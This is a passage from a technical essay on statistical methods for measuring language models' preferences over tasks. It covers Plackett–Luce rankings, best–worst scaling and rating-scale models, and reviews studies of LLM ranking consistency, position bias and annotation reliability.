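where the product runs over the places j from first to second-last. To fit the model, the researcher multiplies these probabilities over all the rankings collected and searches for the utilities that make the result largest.

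The same formula gives the probability of each finishing order in a race. Khetan and Oh (2016), in *Data-driven Rank Breaking for Efficient Rank Aggregation*, give each option a random finishing time, exponentially distributed with mean exp(−u), and rank the options in the order they finish. Exponential times are memoryless, so if B is still running when A finishes, the time B still needs has the same distribution as it had at the start. The contest for second place therefore runs as if A had never entered. Minus the logarithm of each finishing time equals the option's utility plus standard Gumbel noise, so drawing noise once per option and sorting the totals from highest to lowest produces the same ranking probabilities as three separate choices.

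### Six pairs from one ranking

Ranking four items in the order A, B, C, D implies six pairwise results, one for each pair. These results constrain each other, because a ranking that puts A above B and B above C must also put A above C. Six separate comparisons can turn out in 64 ways, and only 24 of those form a ranking. Researchers often fit a Bradley–Terry model to the six implied results as if they were separate answers.

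Treating the pairwise comparisons implied by a ranking as independent overstates the evidence. Suppose the model likes all four tasks equally and ranks them at random. Task A then beats 0, 1, 2 or 3 of the others with equal probability, so its number of wins has a variance of 1.25. Three independent coin tosses would give a variance of only 0.75. An analysis that assumes independence would report standard errors about 23% too small. With ten tasks, the reported standard errors would be about half their proper size.

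The utility estimates are less affected. Han and Xu (2023), in *A unified analysis of likelihood-based estimators in the Plackett-Luce model*, prove that the six-pair method still converges to the right utilities when the rankings are complete and the comparisons connect the options well enough. Khetan and Oh point out that it can fail with partial answers. If each respondent reveals only which item is in third place, for example, counting all the implied pairs equally leaves an error that no amount of data removes. *Two-Sample Testing on Ranked Preference Data and the Role of Modeling Assumptions* (2020) keeps only pairs that share no item, such as A with B and C with D. Under Plackett–Luce these two results are independent, but the method discards the other four pairs. For complete rankings, fitting the Plackett–Luce formula directly uses all the data without treating the six pairs as independent,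 and it takes little computing.

### Best first or worst first

A prompt can also ask for the ranking in reverse, starting with the task the model likes least. The natural counterpart of Plackett–Luce for this case eliminates options one by one. *Choice by Elimination via Deep Neural Networks* (2016) makes an option's probability of elimination proportional to exp(−u), and notes that the resulting distribution over rankings generally differs from that of Plackett–Luce.

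When the model ranks the four tasks by repeatedly removing the worst one left, it removes the insulting user (D) first with probability 0.64. Adding up the probabilities of the six orders in which it can remove B, C and D gives a 0.70 probability that A ranks first, compared with 0.64 when the model picks the best first. The table also shows the result for normal noise with the same standard deviation as before, 1.15.

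| Model of the ranking | A in first place | D in last place |
|---|---|---|
| Plackett–Luce, best first | 0.64 | 0.70 |
| Elimination, worst first | 0.70 | 0.64 |
| Normal noise, either direction | 0.68 | 0.68 |

The difference arises because the Gumbel distribution has a longer tail on the right. Occasionally a task gets a large boost and jumps to the top, ahead of A. With elimination, the longer tail is on the left, so a task occasionally drops to the bottom, below D.

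If the same noisy utilities govern choices and rankings, a ranking is a series of independent choices, and a given ranking is equally likely whether the respondent works from best to worst or from worst to best, then the respondent is indifferent between all the options. H. D. Block and Jacob Marschak proved this general result in 1960, Luce and Patrick Suppes included it in their 1965 handbook chapter, and Yellott (1980) sets it out in *Generalized Thurstone Models for Ranking*.

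The proof is short. Write v for exp(u). For the two directions to agree on pairs, elimination must use the reciprocals 1/v as its weights. Now take three options in the order x, y, z. Setting its best-first probability equal to its worst-first probability and simplifying leaves

v(y)² = v(x) · v(z),

which means that the utility of y lies exactly halfway between the other two. The two directions must agree on every order, so each option in turn has to lie halfway between the others, and that is possible only if all three utilities are equal. The condition also explains why the order A, B, C, D has a probability of 0.31 in both directions, since its utilities are evenly spaced. The order A, B, D, C has a probability of 0.12 best first and 0.15 worst first.

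Yellott found by computer search that with three options, the probability of an order never differs by more than 0.05 between ranking from best to worst and ranking from worst to best. He judged the difference practically impossible to detect in an experiment. But a language model can easily repeat a ranking many times, and about 1,100 rankings in each direction would usually be enough to tell a probability of 0.64 from one of 0.70. A larger gap between the directions would need another cause, such as a change in the utilities when the instruction changes.

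### Other assumptions about noise

Yellott also proves that the direction is irrelevant for any symmetric noise distribution, provided the noise is independent and has the same distribution for every outcome. Normal noise qualifies, which is one argument for a Thurstonian model of rankings. This model draws one noisy utility per outcome for the whole ranking and sorts the outcomes by those utilities. As in the pairwise version, the variances may differ between outcomes. The model is harder to compute because the probability that four normal variables fall in a given order has no simple formula and needs numerical integration. Ragain and Ugander (2018) note in *Choosing to Rank* that sorting one set of noisy utilities gives the same model as repeated choice when the noise is Gumbel, but a different one for other kinds of noise.

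Both models assume that respondents take as much care over third place as over first, but people may not. Economists who fit Plackett–Luce to surveys, which they call rank-ordered logit, often find that the estimated effects shrink as they include more of the lower places in the analysis. Hausman and Ruud (1987), in *Specifying and testing econometric models for rank-ordered data*, found this pattern and proposed a model that lets the noise grow down the list. More noise has the same effect as smaller utilities. If the effective utilities halve with each place, B takes second place with probability 0.51 instead of 0.67, C takes third place with probability 0.56 instead of 0.73, and the probability of the order A, B, C, D falls from 0.31 to 0.18.

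However, shrinking estimates do not prove that noise grows. Yan and Yoo (2014), in *The seeming unreliability of rank-ordered data as a consequence of model misspecification*, give an example with three options whose true utilities are 2.22, 1.11 and 0. The noise is normal, has the same variance as Gumbel noise, and stays constant down the list. A logit gives estimates of 2.33 and 1.30 for the top two options when fitted to first places alone, and 1.97 and 0.95 when fitted to complete rankings. The estimates shrink only because the analyst has assumed the wrong noise distribution.

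Unlike a survey economist, a researcher studying a language model can put a choice from the ranking to the same model again in a fresh context. If the model picks C over D 73% of the time in a separate prompt but only 56% of the time when filling third place, either the lower places are noisier or the text the model has already written is affecting its choice.

### A list written one item at a time

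Economists have also modelled ranking as a process in which a person builds the list in stages, with separate utilities and noise at each stage. This describes a language model quite literally, because each label it writes becomes part of the input from which it computes the next. The probability of the whole list is always the product of the probabilities at each step. Plackett–Luce also requires that the labels already written do not change the odds among those that remain, and that no label is repeated, but the softmax function guarantees neither condition.

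Suppose sampling noise puts D, the insulting user, first. Under Plackett–Luce, A should follow with probability 0.67. But a language model that has listed D first might continue with C, B, A, as if the prompt had asked for the worst first. If the labels are numbers, a model that has written "1, 2" may also add "3" only because 3 usually comes next. Drawing labels at random from the alphabet, as *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* does for pairs, would reduce this second risk. With an open-weight model, a researcher can write D in first place and read off the probabilities for second place.

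A model can also leave out an item or repeat one. *Measuring the Inconsistency of Large Language Models in Preferential Ranking* (Zhao, Wang and Peng, 2024) found repeats in under 1% of rankings, but its lists had only four items and its prompts forbade repetition. In *When Does Permutation Instability Generalize?* (Du, 2026), which used lists of 20, the software chose only among labels the model had not yet used. This ensures a complete list but hides how often the model would have made a mistake.

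Discarding faulty lists is risky if the model tends to leave out tasks it dislikes. Ragain and Ugander show how to keep a list that stops early. The likelihood includes only the choices the respondent made, so a list that ends after A and B contributes 0.64 × 0.67. This assumes that the missing items rank below the listed ones, so an item the model skipped by accident would get too low a utility.

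If a model is so consistent that it puts A first every time, the likelihood keeps rising as A's utility increases, so the estimate goes to infinity. The software in *Modelling rankings in R* prevents this by adding a few comparisons with an imaginary item.

Some studies don't have the model write a list. *LLM-based Listwise Reranking under the Effect of Positional Bias* (2026) explains that a program can instead have the model compute a single token and sort all the labels by their logits at that point. This prevents omissions, but it amounts to a multi-option choice. In the example, C would rank above D because their first-place probabilities are 0.09 and 0.03, and the model would never compare just those two tasks.

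### The 2024 study of ranking consistency

Zhao and colleagues ran an early systematic test of whether language models rank consistently. They took the first 20 questions from each of the 57 subjects in MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exam questions, and asked five models to rank the four answers to each of the 1,140 questions. The models were GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4o, Llama 3 70B and two versions of Qwen 1.5, all far weaker than the models of 2026. The rankings reflect judgments of correctness and provide little evidence about the models' preferences.

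Zhao and colleagues had the models rank the answers from most to least preferred and then from least to most preferred. Once the second list was reversed, it matched the first exactly on only 28% of questions for GPT-3.5 Turbo and 45% for GPT-4o, with the other models in between. The failure of reversibility in Plackett–Luce cannot explain this, because the temperature was zero and fixed utilities would have given the same order in both directions.

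Exam questions make the test hard, because a model may have no preference among the three wrong answers. GPT-4o ranked the same answer first in 85% of cases. In those cases, its order for the other three answers also matched about half the time, compared with one time in six by chance.

Zhao and colleagues also asked the models about every pair of answers in both orders. The models picked the same answer both times in 67% to 83% of cases, compared with 50% for random choices. GPT-4o was the least consistent on this test, though it had been the most consistent in the reversed rankings. To look for cycles, they scored how well the pairwise choices fit into a single order. The models scored between 89 and 97 out of 100, where random choices would score 59. These scores are much closer to perfect than to chance, although the paper's introduction calls them poor transitivity. Position effects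 were therefore a larger problem than cycles.

A third experiment removed one answer and had the models rank the other three again. The researchers compared the new order with the old one on a scale where 100 means no change. When they removed a wrong answer, the average similarity ranged from about 65 for Llama to 81 for GPT-4o. Removing the correct answer lowered it to between 50 and 66, although the order of three wrong answers should not depend on whether the correct one is listed. This violates the independence of irrelevant alternatives, which the Plackett–Luce model assumes.

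Ranking also changed the models' first choice. For four of the five models, the answer they ranked first was correct about 5 percentage points less often than the answer they gave when asked for just one. GPT-4o's first-ranked answer was correct nearly 6 points more often.

### The order of the input list

Most research on list order since then comes from recommender systems, where a language model judges relevance on someone else's behalf, sorting films or books by how well they suit a user. Bito, Ren and He (2026), in *Position Bias Undermines Preference Consistency in Listwise LLM-Based Reranking*, gave three small models lists of 25 items, each in 20 random orders. They read the rankings from token probabilities, so neither sampling noise nor faulty lists affected the result. They measured agreement with Kendall's tau, which is the share of pairs that two rankings put in the same order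 minus the share they put in opposite orders. The average tau was between 0.58 and 0.70, so the rankings from two shuffles of the same list disagreed on an average of 15% to 21% of pairs.

Merging the rankings from three shuffles raised tau to between 0.72 and 0.80. In another method, the model is asked for the best item, that item is removed, and the rest are shuffled before the model is asked again. This carries out the repeated choice that Plackett–Luce describes, and it raised tau further, to between 0.76 and 0.83. Each choice starts from a fresh prompt, so the items already picked cannot influence the next one, but a list of 25 takes 25 prompts instead of one.

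Bito and colleagues also show that a method can treat input positions evenly and still rank items inconsistently. One correction method made items from every input position about equally likely to reach the top five, yet its tau was below 0.13. A researcher who checks only whether early items do better than late ones could therefore miss a ranking that changes almost completely with every shuffle.

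*One Pass, Any Order* (2026), by the same three researchers, traces the effect to two features of the standard architecture. A model reads a list from left to right, so its internal representation of the fifth item includes information about the first four. An item's position encoding also changes when the item moves. The researchers built a version without these two influences, and it gives the same ranking for any input order. This method requires changing the model, so it can't be used on a model available only through a company's interface.

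Comparing two input orders is not enough to identify the lists that need shuffling and save effort on the rest. Du ranked films and videos with two 7-billion-parameter models and measured how much the top ten changed between two input orders. This measure only weakly predicted the change across four new orders, with correlations between −0.06 and 0.28. The correlations rose to between 0.60 and 0.72 when the set of four included the original two orders, because both measurements then used some of the same rankings.

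Studies of a model's own values face similar problems. *Do Language Models Think Consistently?* (2025) has models write 5, 10 or 20 arguments, starting with those that express their most preferred values, and scores each value by where it first appears. There is no input list to shuffle, but a value that no argument mentions goes unranked, perhaps only because it has little to do with the topic.

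Order also affects rankings built from pairwise choices. When Wasson and colleagues reversed the order of the two acts in every pair, the principle Grok had ranked as the worst to violate in one set fell to second from last.

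## Naming the best and the worst

In response to a best–worst prompt, a model picks the best and worst items from a set without ranking the ones in between. In *Best-Worst Scaling More Reliable than Rating Scales*, Kiritchenko and Mohammad (2017) trace the format to Jordan Louviere, who introduced it in 1991, building on work by Anthony Marley and R. Duncan Luce in the 1960s. Market researchers often call it MaxDiff, short for maximum difference.

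### From sets of four to a score

The four tasks of the running example make only one set, so suppose we add nine more tasks. A researcher can arrange the 13 tasks in 13 sets of four so that each task appears four times and every pair of tasks appears together exactly once. This kind of arrangement is called a balanced incomplete block design, and Marley, Flynn and Louviere (2008) describe it as a frequent choice in *Probabilistic Models of Set-Dependent and Attribute-Level Best-Worst Choice*. For long lists, researchers can draw the sets at random under looser constraints. Kiritchenko and Mohammad drew 6,414 sets for 3,207 English terms, with each term in eight different sets.

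The language model then receives one set per prompt, in shuffled order, and names the best and worst tasks. If it names the same task as both, the software repeats the prompt.

Suppose the model names conversation (A) as best and the insulting user (D) as worst. A then beats B, C and D, and both B and C beat D. That settles five of the six pairs, all but B against C. *CHEER-Ekman* (2025), which had language models label emotions this way, equates one answer with six comparisons instead of five. As with a full ranking, the implied pairs are not independent evidence.

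The usual score for an outcome is

s = (times best − times worst) / appearances,

which runs from −1 for an outcome that is always worst to 1 for one that is always best.

### Two models of the double answer

In *Some probabilistic models of best, worst, and best–worst choices* (2005), Marley and Louviere worked out how the probabilities of best, worst and best–worst choices might be related. In their maximum-difference model, the probability of naming x as best and y as worst is

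P(x, y) = exp(u(x) − u(y)) / Σ exp(u(r) − u(s)),

where the sum runs over every ordered pair of different options in the set. Four options give 12 such pairs. The difference between A and D is 3, its exponential is 20.09, and the 12 exponentials add up to 44.44, so "A best, D worst" has a probability of 0.45.

Two different processes lead to this formula. A respondent could compare all 12 differences, each with its own Gumbel noise, and report the largest. Or the respondent could pick a best option and, independently, a worst one, and start again whenever both picks are the same option, which would happen 8% of the time in the example.

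The alternative is to choose the best option first and then the worst of the rest. A is best with probability 0.64, as in any multi-option choice. For the worst of B, C and D, the utilities change sign, so the weights are 0.37, 1 and 2.72, and D is chosen with probability 2.72 / 4.09 = 0.67. The probability of choosing A as best and D as worst is the product, 0.43. De Palma and Kilani (2023), in *Best, worst, and best&worst choice probabilities for logit and reverse logit models*, point out that most software packages fit this sequential version under the name MaxDiff, so a reader cannot tell from the label alone which model produced a set of utilities.

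A language model that writes "1, 4" produces its two answers in sequence, and the second depends on the first. The sequential model is therefore the more natural description, though it also requires that one set of utilities governs both steps. The probability of this one pair of answers does little to distinguish the models. A Plackett–Luce ranking also puts A first and D last with probability 0.45, and telling 0.45 from 0.43 would take about 3,500 answers to this one set.

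Marley and colleagues give a condition that separates the two models better. It uses the product of the probability of an answer ("A best, D worst") and the probability of its reverse ("D best, A worst"). Under the maximum-difference model the utilities cancel, so the product is the same for every pair in the set, here 0.0005. Under the sequential model it is 0.0012 for A and D but 0.0006 for B and C. However, only 0.1% to 0.3% of answers are "D best, A worst", so the test is practical mainly with open-weight models, where a researcher can read the token probabilities directly.

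### When counting is enough

Under the maximum-difference model, each answer adds u(best) − u(worst) to the log-likelihood, minus a term that depends on the set shown but not on the answer. Summed over the whole experiment, each outcome's utility is therefore multiplied by the number of times it was chosen as best minus the number of times it was chosen as worst. Once the sets are fixed, these differences contain all the information the answers provide about the utilities. *Models of best–worst choice and ranking among multiattribute options (profiles)* states this result for the model in general.

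The score is still not a utility. When the gaps between options are small compared with the noise, exp(u(x) − u(y)) is roughly 1 + u(x) − u(y), and an option's expected score in a set of four is about two thirds of the difference between its utility and the set's average. With wider gaps, the relation is no longer linear. In the running example, the two-thirds rule would give A a score of 1.00 and B 0.33, but the model's actual expected scores are 0.67 and 0.16, with C and D at −0.16 and −0.67. The three equal steps in utility become steps of 0.50, 0.33 and 0.50 in score.

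An outcome's count-based score also depends on which other outcomes appear in its sets. Strong rivals lower the score, while a fitted model corrects for this. Kiritchenko and Mohammad cite earlier work in which counts and multinomial-logit estimates gave similar results. That should hold when the design is balanced and the answers are fairly noisy, but language models can be very decisive. An outcome that wins all eight of its sets scores 1 whether its margin over the others is narrow or wide.

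A score near zero can mean that the model never picks the outcome as best or worst, or that it names it best in some sets and worst in others. The second pattern would occur for an outcome with a very noisy utility, like z in the earlier Thurstonian example. Reporting the best and worst counts separately distinguishes the two cases and requires no extra data.

Best–worst answers, like other comparisons, cannot show whether an outcome is good or only better than the other options. Louviere suggested a follow-up question, which Sawtooth Software describes for surveys about product features. It asks whether all, some or none of the four features shown are important. A researcher could similarly show a language model four tasks and ask whether it would welcome all, some or none of them. The answers would place a zero point on the scale between tasks the model would welcome and tasks it would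 not.

### Testing whether "worst" mirrors "best"

Both models use the same utilities for "best" and "worst" choices, with the sign reversed for "worst". *Are Best and Worst Choices Inconsistent?* reviews 119 studies in agricultural and environmental economics and finds that 114 assumed this without testing it. In its own case study, only some respondents seemed to choose inconsistently.

The check takes little effort with a language model. The researcher shows the same sets in fresh contexts, sometimes asking only for the best and sometimes only for the worst, and fits utilities to the two kinds of answer separately. If the "worst" utilities are the "best" ones with the sign reversed and shrunk by a constant factor, the worst answers are noisier but follow the same order. If no such factor fits, the two kinds of answer depend on different considerations. Another run with both questions in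 one prompt would show whether asking for the worst changes the answer about the best.

A small misfit is no cause for alarm, because one noisy ranking generally cannot give logit probabilities for both answers, much as Plackett–Luce cannot hold in both directions. De Palma and Kilani give an identity that avoids the problem, because it holds for noise of any shape. Take A, B and C. C is worst exactly when it beats neither of the others, so

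P(C worst) = 1 − P(C over A) − P(C over B) + P(C best),

where the last term adds back the cases that the subtractions counted twice. In the running example this gives 1 − 0.12 − 0.27 + 0.09 = 0.70, while a logit with reversed signs predicts 0.67. A measured figure of 0.50 would be a real discrepancy. It need not come from the word "worst", though, because the identity combines pairs with a set of three, and language models often change their odds when the list gets longer.

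Models may also misread the question. *How Do LLMs Change Predictions Under Negation?* (2026) finds that both open and closed models often repeat their original answer when a prompt negates the question. In a prompt that asks only for the worst task, this error would put conversation in last place. In a double prompt, where the labels must differ, the model might instead name its runner-up as worst. Both statistical models give "A best, B worst" a probability of about 6%, so a much higher share would suggest a reading error.

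*Aligning with Logic* (2024) measures consistency on pairs as the share of comparisons in which a language model reverses its judgement when asked which option is worse instead of which is better. Random variation in sampled answers can lower this score even when the model's underlying preferences are consistent. A model that names A as better 73% of the time, and B as worse equally often, would give matching answers in only 61% of independent trials. A model that always names the first option would score zero, but so would one that fails to understand negation, and the score does not distinguish between them.

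An option's position in the list can affect "most" and "least" answers differently. Campbell and Erdem (2015) asked consumers which institutions they trusted most and least, and estimated that about half of them used position as a cue. The bias was stronger for "most" than for "least". It is not known whether language models share this pattern, so a researcher should measure position effects separately for the two answers.

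### What human annotators gain from it

Most of the evidence for best–worst scaling comes from annotation, in which people or language models judge how much of some property a text has. Kiritchenko and Mohammad ran the standard comparison of it with ratings. Crowdworkers judged how positive or negative 3,207 words and short phrases were. Twenty people rated each term from −4 to 4, and ten people answered each best–worst set, giving about 64,000 answers for each method.

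Kiritchenko and Mohammad then split the answers at random into halves, scored the terms using each half, and correlated the two rankings. The average correlation over 100 such splits was 0.98 for best–worst scaling and 0.95 for ratings. Best–worst scaling reached 0.95 with 30% as many answers. They counted one best–worst answer as equal to one rating, although a best–worst answer requires reading four terms and making two choices. They did not try to measure the difference in effort.

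The gap was much wider for difficult phrases. For 83 positive phrases that contain a negation, such as "nothing wrong", split-half reliability was 0.79 with best–worst scaling and 0.17 with ratings. The two methods' scores correlated at 0.93 over all terms but at −0.05 for these phrases. Some of that drop is expected, since the phrases probably lie close together in meaning and any noise can reorder them, but best–worst scaling was far more reliable over the same narrow range.

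High reliability means that new answers from the same kind of people would give much the same order, not that the order is right. Part of the advantage comes from comparing items within a set, which removes differences in how people use a rating scale. That part does not apply when all the answers come from a single language model.

### Language models as annotators

In *You are an expert annotator*, Bagdon, Karmalker and colleagues (2024) put the same question to GPT-3.5 Turbo, which is now several generations old. The model judged how strongly tweets expressed joy, anger, fear or sadness. The researchers compared its scores with human scores and averaged the correlation over the four emotions.

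| Format | Mean correlation with human scores |
|---|---|
| Best–worst, sets of four | 0.78 |
| Pairwise comparison, 200 tweets per emotion | 0.77 |
| Rating four tweets in one prompt | 0.66 |
| Rating one tweet per prompt | 0.62 |

The rating figures come from the best of six scales that Bagdon and colleagues tried. On a scale from 0 to 1 without full descriptions of its levels, single ratings reached only about 0.14. Showing four tweets at once raised the best rating result slightly, so the added context explains only a little of best–worst scaling's lead.

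The comparison also favoured best–worst scaling because the human scores came from best–worst answers, and GPT-3.5 saw the same sets of four as the people had. Bagdon and colleagues therefore repeated the test on news headlines that people had rated from 0 to 100. When each prompt asked about one emotion, the mean correlation across the six emotions was 0.58 for best–worst scaling and 0.55 for the better of the two rating scales. When a prompt covered all six emotions, as the original human task had, the mean was 0.61 for ratings and 0.57 for best–worst scaling. Agreement was highest when the model answered in the format that had produced the human scores. Comparing one format's results with another's may therefore not show which format is most accurate.

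GPT-3.5 gave only 388 unusable answers in about 200,000 requests, while the 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 failed on nearly 10% of prompts. Increasing the number of sets per tweet from two to twelve raised the correlation only from 0.78 to 0.79.

*Quantification of Biodiversity from Historical Survey Text with LLM-based Best-Worst Scaling* (Haider, Perschl and Rehbein, 2025) looks at the two answers separately. The study used Bavarian foresters' replies to an 1845 government survey, which describe how common various animals were, from ducks that cover a river in whole swarms to a lynx that very rarely wanders over from Tyrol. Three language models and seven German-speaking postgraduates picked the most and the least frequent animal in sets of four. Haider and colleagues measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 at chance level and 1 when two judges always agree.

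| Judges | Agreement on "best" | Agreement on "worst" |
|---|---|---|
| People with GPT-4 | 0.54 | 0.62 |
| People with DeepSeek-V3 | 0.60 | 0.62 |
| People with Ministral 8B | 0.48 | 0.45 |
| People with each other | 0.59 | 0.60 |
| GPT-4 with DeepSeek-V3 | 0.73 | 0.69 |

People agreed with the two larger models more often on the worst item than on the best, though the difference is clear only for GPT-4. GPT-4 and DeepSeek agreed with each other more often on the best item. Each person judged only 50 sets, so a single kappa of 0.6 has a standard error of roughly 0.09, and the individual results vary accordingly. One annotator had a kappa with GPT-4 of 0.68 on "best" and 0.55 on "worst", while another had 0.44 and 0.71. Haider and colleagues suspect an artefact of their data, perhaps because the foresters wrote more distinctly about rare animals than about common ones. Two judges can agree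 more easily on the worst item than on the best even when each uses one consistent scale, so these figures do not test the mirror assumption.

### A model's own preferences

No published study appears to apply best–worst scaling to a language model's own preferences. The Center for AI Safety's *CAIS AI Values Dashboard*, for example, uses thousands of pairwise choices to rank people, companies and countries by how much models such as Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.5 favour them.

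Several studies come close to asking language models for their own best and worst options. *Are We Aligned?* (2025) had models select the five most important of 12 values, but not the least important. *Quantifying and Mitigating Socially Desirable Responding in LLMs* (2026) had models describe themselves by responding to 30 pairs of statements, each on a seven-point scale. *A Forced-Choice Neural Cognitive Diagnostic Model of Personality Testing* (2025) describes a closer method from human personality tests, in which respondents mark the statements most and least like them. *Finding Common Ground in a Sea of Alternatives* (2026) asks language models for their most and least preferred statements on a topic, but each model answers as an assigned persona.

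The most relevant result comes from *Accelerate Creation of Product Claims Using Generative AI* (Liang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), in which the consumer-goods company P&G used language models to predict which advertising claims shoppers would like. When a model ranked all the claims in one pass, its ranking did not match the consumer data to a statistically significant degree. Picking the best and the worst from random sets of five worked much better. The strongest results came from small models trained on about 100,000 examples from past consumer studies, while GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 still missed all of the top three claims. Small sets may be easier for a language model than long lists, which would also help when eliciting its own preferences, but the models in this study were imitating consumers.

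The arithmetic is the same for preferences as for annotation, because an answer settles five pairs whatever the question is about, and the formulas apply to any utilities. Models that can follow the instruction for tweets can presumably also follow it for tasks.

The accuracy figures do not apply to language models, because there is no human answer key for what a model prefers. A researcher cannot simply borrow the reliability figures either. At temperature zero, a model will usually give the same answer to the same prompt, so splitting repeated answers into halves would produce near-perfect but meaningless reliability. The halves would have to contain different sets of items, in different orders.

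The mirror assumption is also riskier for preferences. "Most frequent" and "least frequent" are opposite ends of a single property, but a model might choose its favourite task by how interesting it is and its least favourite by how much harm it could do. It might then pick explaining how a nerve agent works as best in some sets and worst in others. That task's score would be near zero, like the score for copying addresses, which the model might rarely pick as either.

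## Rating each outcome on a scale

A rating prompt shows a language model one outcome and asks for a number. Ren and colleagues gave models transcripts of conversations, formatted as if the models had taken part in them, and asked how happy each conversation had made them feel. *Do bots feel bad?* reproduces their scale, which labels every step from 1 ("very unhappy") to 7 ("very happy"). Martorell and Bianchi (2026) note in *Don't Ask* that Anthropic also has its models rate their own sentiment for its welfare assessments.

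### Utilities and thresholds

A choice shows which of two noisy utilities is higher, while a rating shows only the range in which one noisy utility falls. An ordered-response model therefore keeps the utility u and the random noise, and adds a rising series of thresholds τ(1), τ(2) and so on. The language model answers 1 if the noisy utility lies below τ(1), 2 if it lies between τ(1) and τ(2), and, on a seven-point scale, 7 if it lies above τ(6). This gives

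P(rating ≤ k) = F(τ(k) − u),

where F is the cumulative distribution of the noise. The probability of one particular rating is the difference between two neighbouring values of this formula.

In the running example, conversation (A), fixing a program (B), copying addresses (C) and the insulting user (D) have utilities of 2, 1, 0 and −1. Normal noise with a standard deviation of 1.15 makes A beat B in 73% of pairs. With thresholds at −2.5, −1.5, −0.5, 0.5, 1.5 and 2.5, the noiseless ratings are 6, 5, 4 and 3. Now suppose the model rarely uses 5 and moves to 6 at a utility of 0.75 instead of 1.5.

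| Task | 3 or lower | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | Mean rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1% | 8% | 4% | 53% | 33% | 6.08 |
| B | 10% | 24% | 8% | 49% | 10% | 5.24 |
| C | 33% | 34% | 7% | 24% | 1% | 4.16 |
| D | 67% | 24% | 3% | 6% | 0% | 3.07 |

The most likely rating is 6 for both A and B. At temperature zero, the model would give the two tasks the same rating every time but would also choose A over B every time. If it samples one rating for each task, A gets the higher rating in 54% of cases, B does in 14%, and they tie in 32%. A researcher who sees two sixes therefore cannot conclude that the model is indifferent.

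The thresholds have to be the same for all outcomes. If they could vary freely from task to task, data from only one respondent couldn't distinguish a change in a threshold from a change in the task's utility.

### Averages and token probabilities

Most studies skip the thresholds and average the ratings, which treats every step on the scale as the same size. In the example, tasks A, B and C are spaced one unit of utility apart, but the mean ratings of A and B differ by 0.84, while those of B and C differ by 1.08.

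If the noise is the same for every outcome, an outcome with a higher utility has a higher expected rating, so averaging the ratings distorts the distances between outcomes but keeps their order. With unequal noise, the order can also change. Suppose one outcome gets a 4 half the time and a 6 half the time, while another gets a 5 90% of the time and a 6 otherwise. The second has the higher mean rating, 5.1 against 5.0. But if we replace each rating with the middle of its range of utilities (0 for a 4, about 0.6 for a 5 and 1.6 for a 6), the first outcome averages about 0.8 and the second about 0.7.

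Labelling the points on a rating scale doesn't guarantee that they are evenly spaced. Han, Yu and colleagues (2024) point out in *Baby Bear* that "moderately negative" may be closer to "slightly negative" than to "strongly negative", or the other way round. The Happier Lives Institute's *Can we trust wellbeing surveys?* raises the same problem for people who rate their lives from 0 to 10.

Where a researcher can read a model's token probabilities, one prompt can replace many repetitions. The expected rating is

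Σ k · p(k),

where p(k) is the probability that the model answers k. For A this is 6.08, the figure that sampled ratings would approach, while the most likely answer is simply 6. *Judging It, Washing It* (2025), which had a language model score companies' climate disclosures, found that weighting the scores by probability separated A-List companies from the rest better than taking the single number the model wrote.

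*Language-model ratings of depression reflect the rater more than the patient* (2026) adds up the probabilities of each answer's variants, such as "3" with and without a leading space, and rescales the totals to sum to one. An answer with two variants at 0.25 each therefore ranks above an answer with one variant at 0.40, even though a model that always writes its most probable token would give the second answer. On scales that go above 9, the program also has to distinguish the answer "1" from the start of "12".

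The score is also harder to find when the model reasons first, because the reasoning may contain other digits ("Step 2"). *VLM Judges Can Rank but Cannot Score* (2026) looks for the digit after the word "Score" and uses cruder rules when that word is missing. Gemini 2.5 Flash returned only the 20 most probable tokens, so the study had to assign an arbitrary small probability to any rating outside that list.

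Token probabilities add little if the model is nearly certain of its answer. *A large-scale evaluation of commonsense knowledge in humans and large language models* (2025) found that most models gave probabilities close to 0 or 1 on yes/no questions about common sense. If a model's probabilities for each rating are that extreme, its expected rating is almost a whole number.

An expected rating still assumes equal steps, but the ordered-response model can use the same probabilities without that assumption. In the example, the probability of a rating of 6 or lower is 0.67 for A and 0.90 for B. The standard normal distribution reaches these probabilities at 0.43 and 1.30. Multiplying the difference of 0.87 by the noise of 1.15 gives a utility gap of 1, which is the true value. The threshold between 5 and 6 gives the same gap, even though it is oddly placed. If real ratings gave clearly different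 gaps at different thresholds, the model of equal noise and shared thresholds would be wrong.

### The zero point

A labelled midpoint gives ratings the zero point that comparisons lack. In the example, a 4 covers utilities from −0.5 to 0.5, so zero lies in the middle of the neutral range. Without the label, we could not locate zero, because the ordered-response formula gives the same probabilities if we add 10 to every utility and every threshold.

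In surveys of people, the neutral point is hard to locate when a scale has numbers but no neutral label. The Happier Lives Institute's *Current estimates of the neutral point and some conceptual notes* (2026) discusses where on a scale from 0 to 10 a life stops being good. A neutral point of 5 seems too high, because it implies that everyone who reports a 4 has a bad life. A neutral point of 0 implies that no life can be bad, even one of constant agony. Anything in between looks arbitrary. Martorell and Bianchi asked their models for a number from 0 to 9, a range with no middle digit.

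Rating outcomes one at a time also keeps the other options out of the prompt. In *Pairwise or Pointwise?*, Tripathi, Wadhwa and colleagues (2025) had two Llama 3 models rank three responses to a prompt, then replaced one of them. The order of the other two reversed in 7% to 17% of cases. Replacing one response cannot affect the separate ratings of the others, because the replacement is not in their prompts.

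A researcher can give choice data a zero point by adding a reference option. Let R be "you receive no task", and suppose its utility is 0.5. Under the Bradley–Terry model, B then beats R 62% of the time and C beats R 38% of the time. Measured from R, A's utility is 1.5, B's is 0.5, C's is −0.5 and D's is −1.5. The small experiment with tasks from the Claude 4 system card used "Do nothing" as its reference option. Ford, Bahk and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent*, use "buying nothing" as the zero of a dollar scale, since the most a person would pay for a flight is the price at which buying it and not buying it are equally good.

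A reference option and a labelled midpoint can give different zero points. C's most likely rating is 4, "neither good nor bad", but the model chooses R over C in most pairs. Both results can be right, because a model might like having nothing to do. A model trained to be helpful might instead dislike it, and could then find a task unpleasant even if it chooses that task over R. The reference option shows whether the model would take the task over the alternative, which may be all a developer needs to know when deciding whether to let models decline work.

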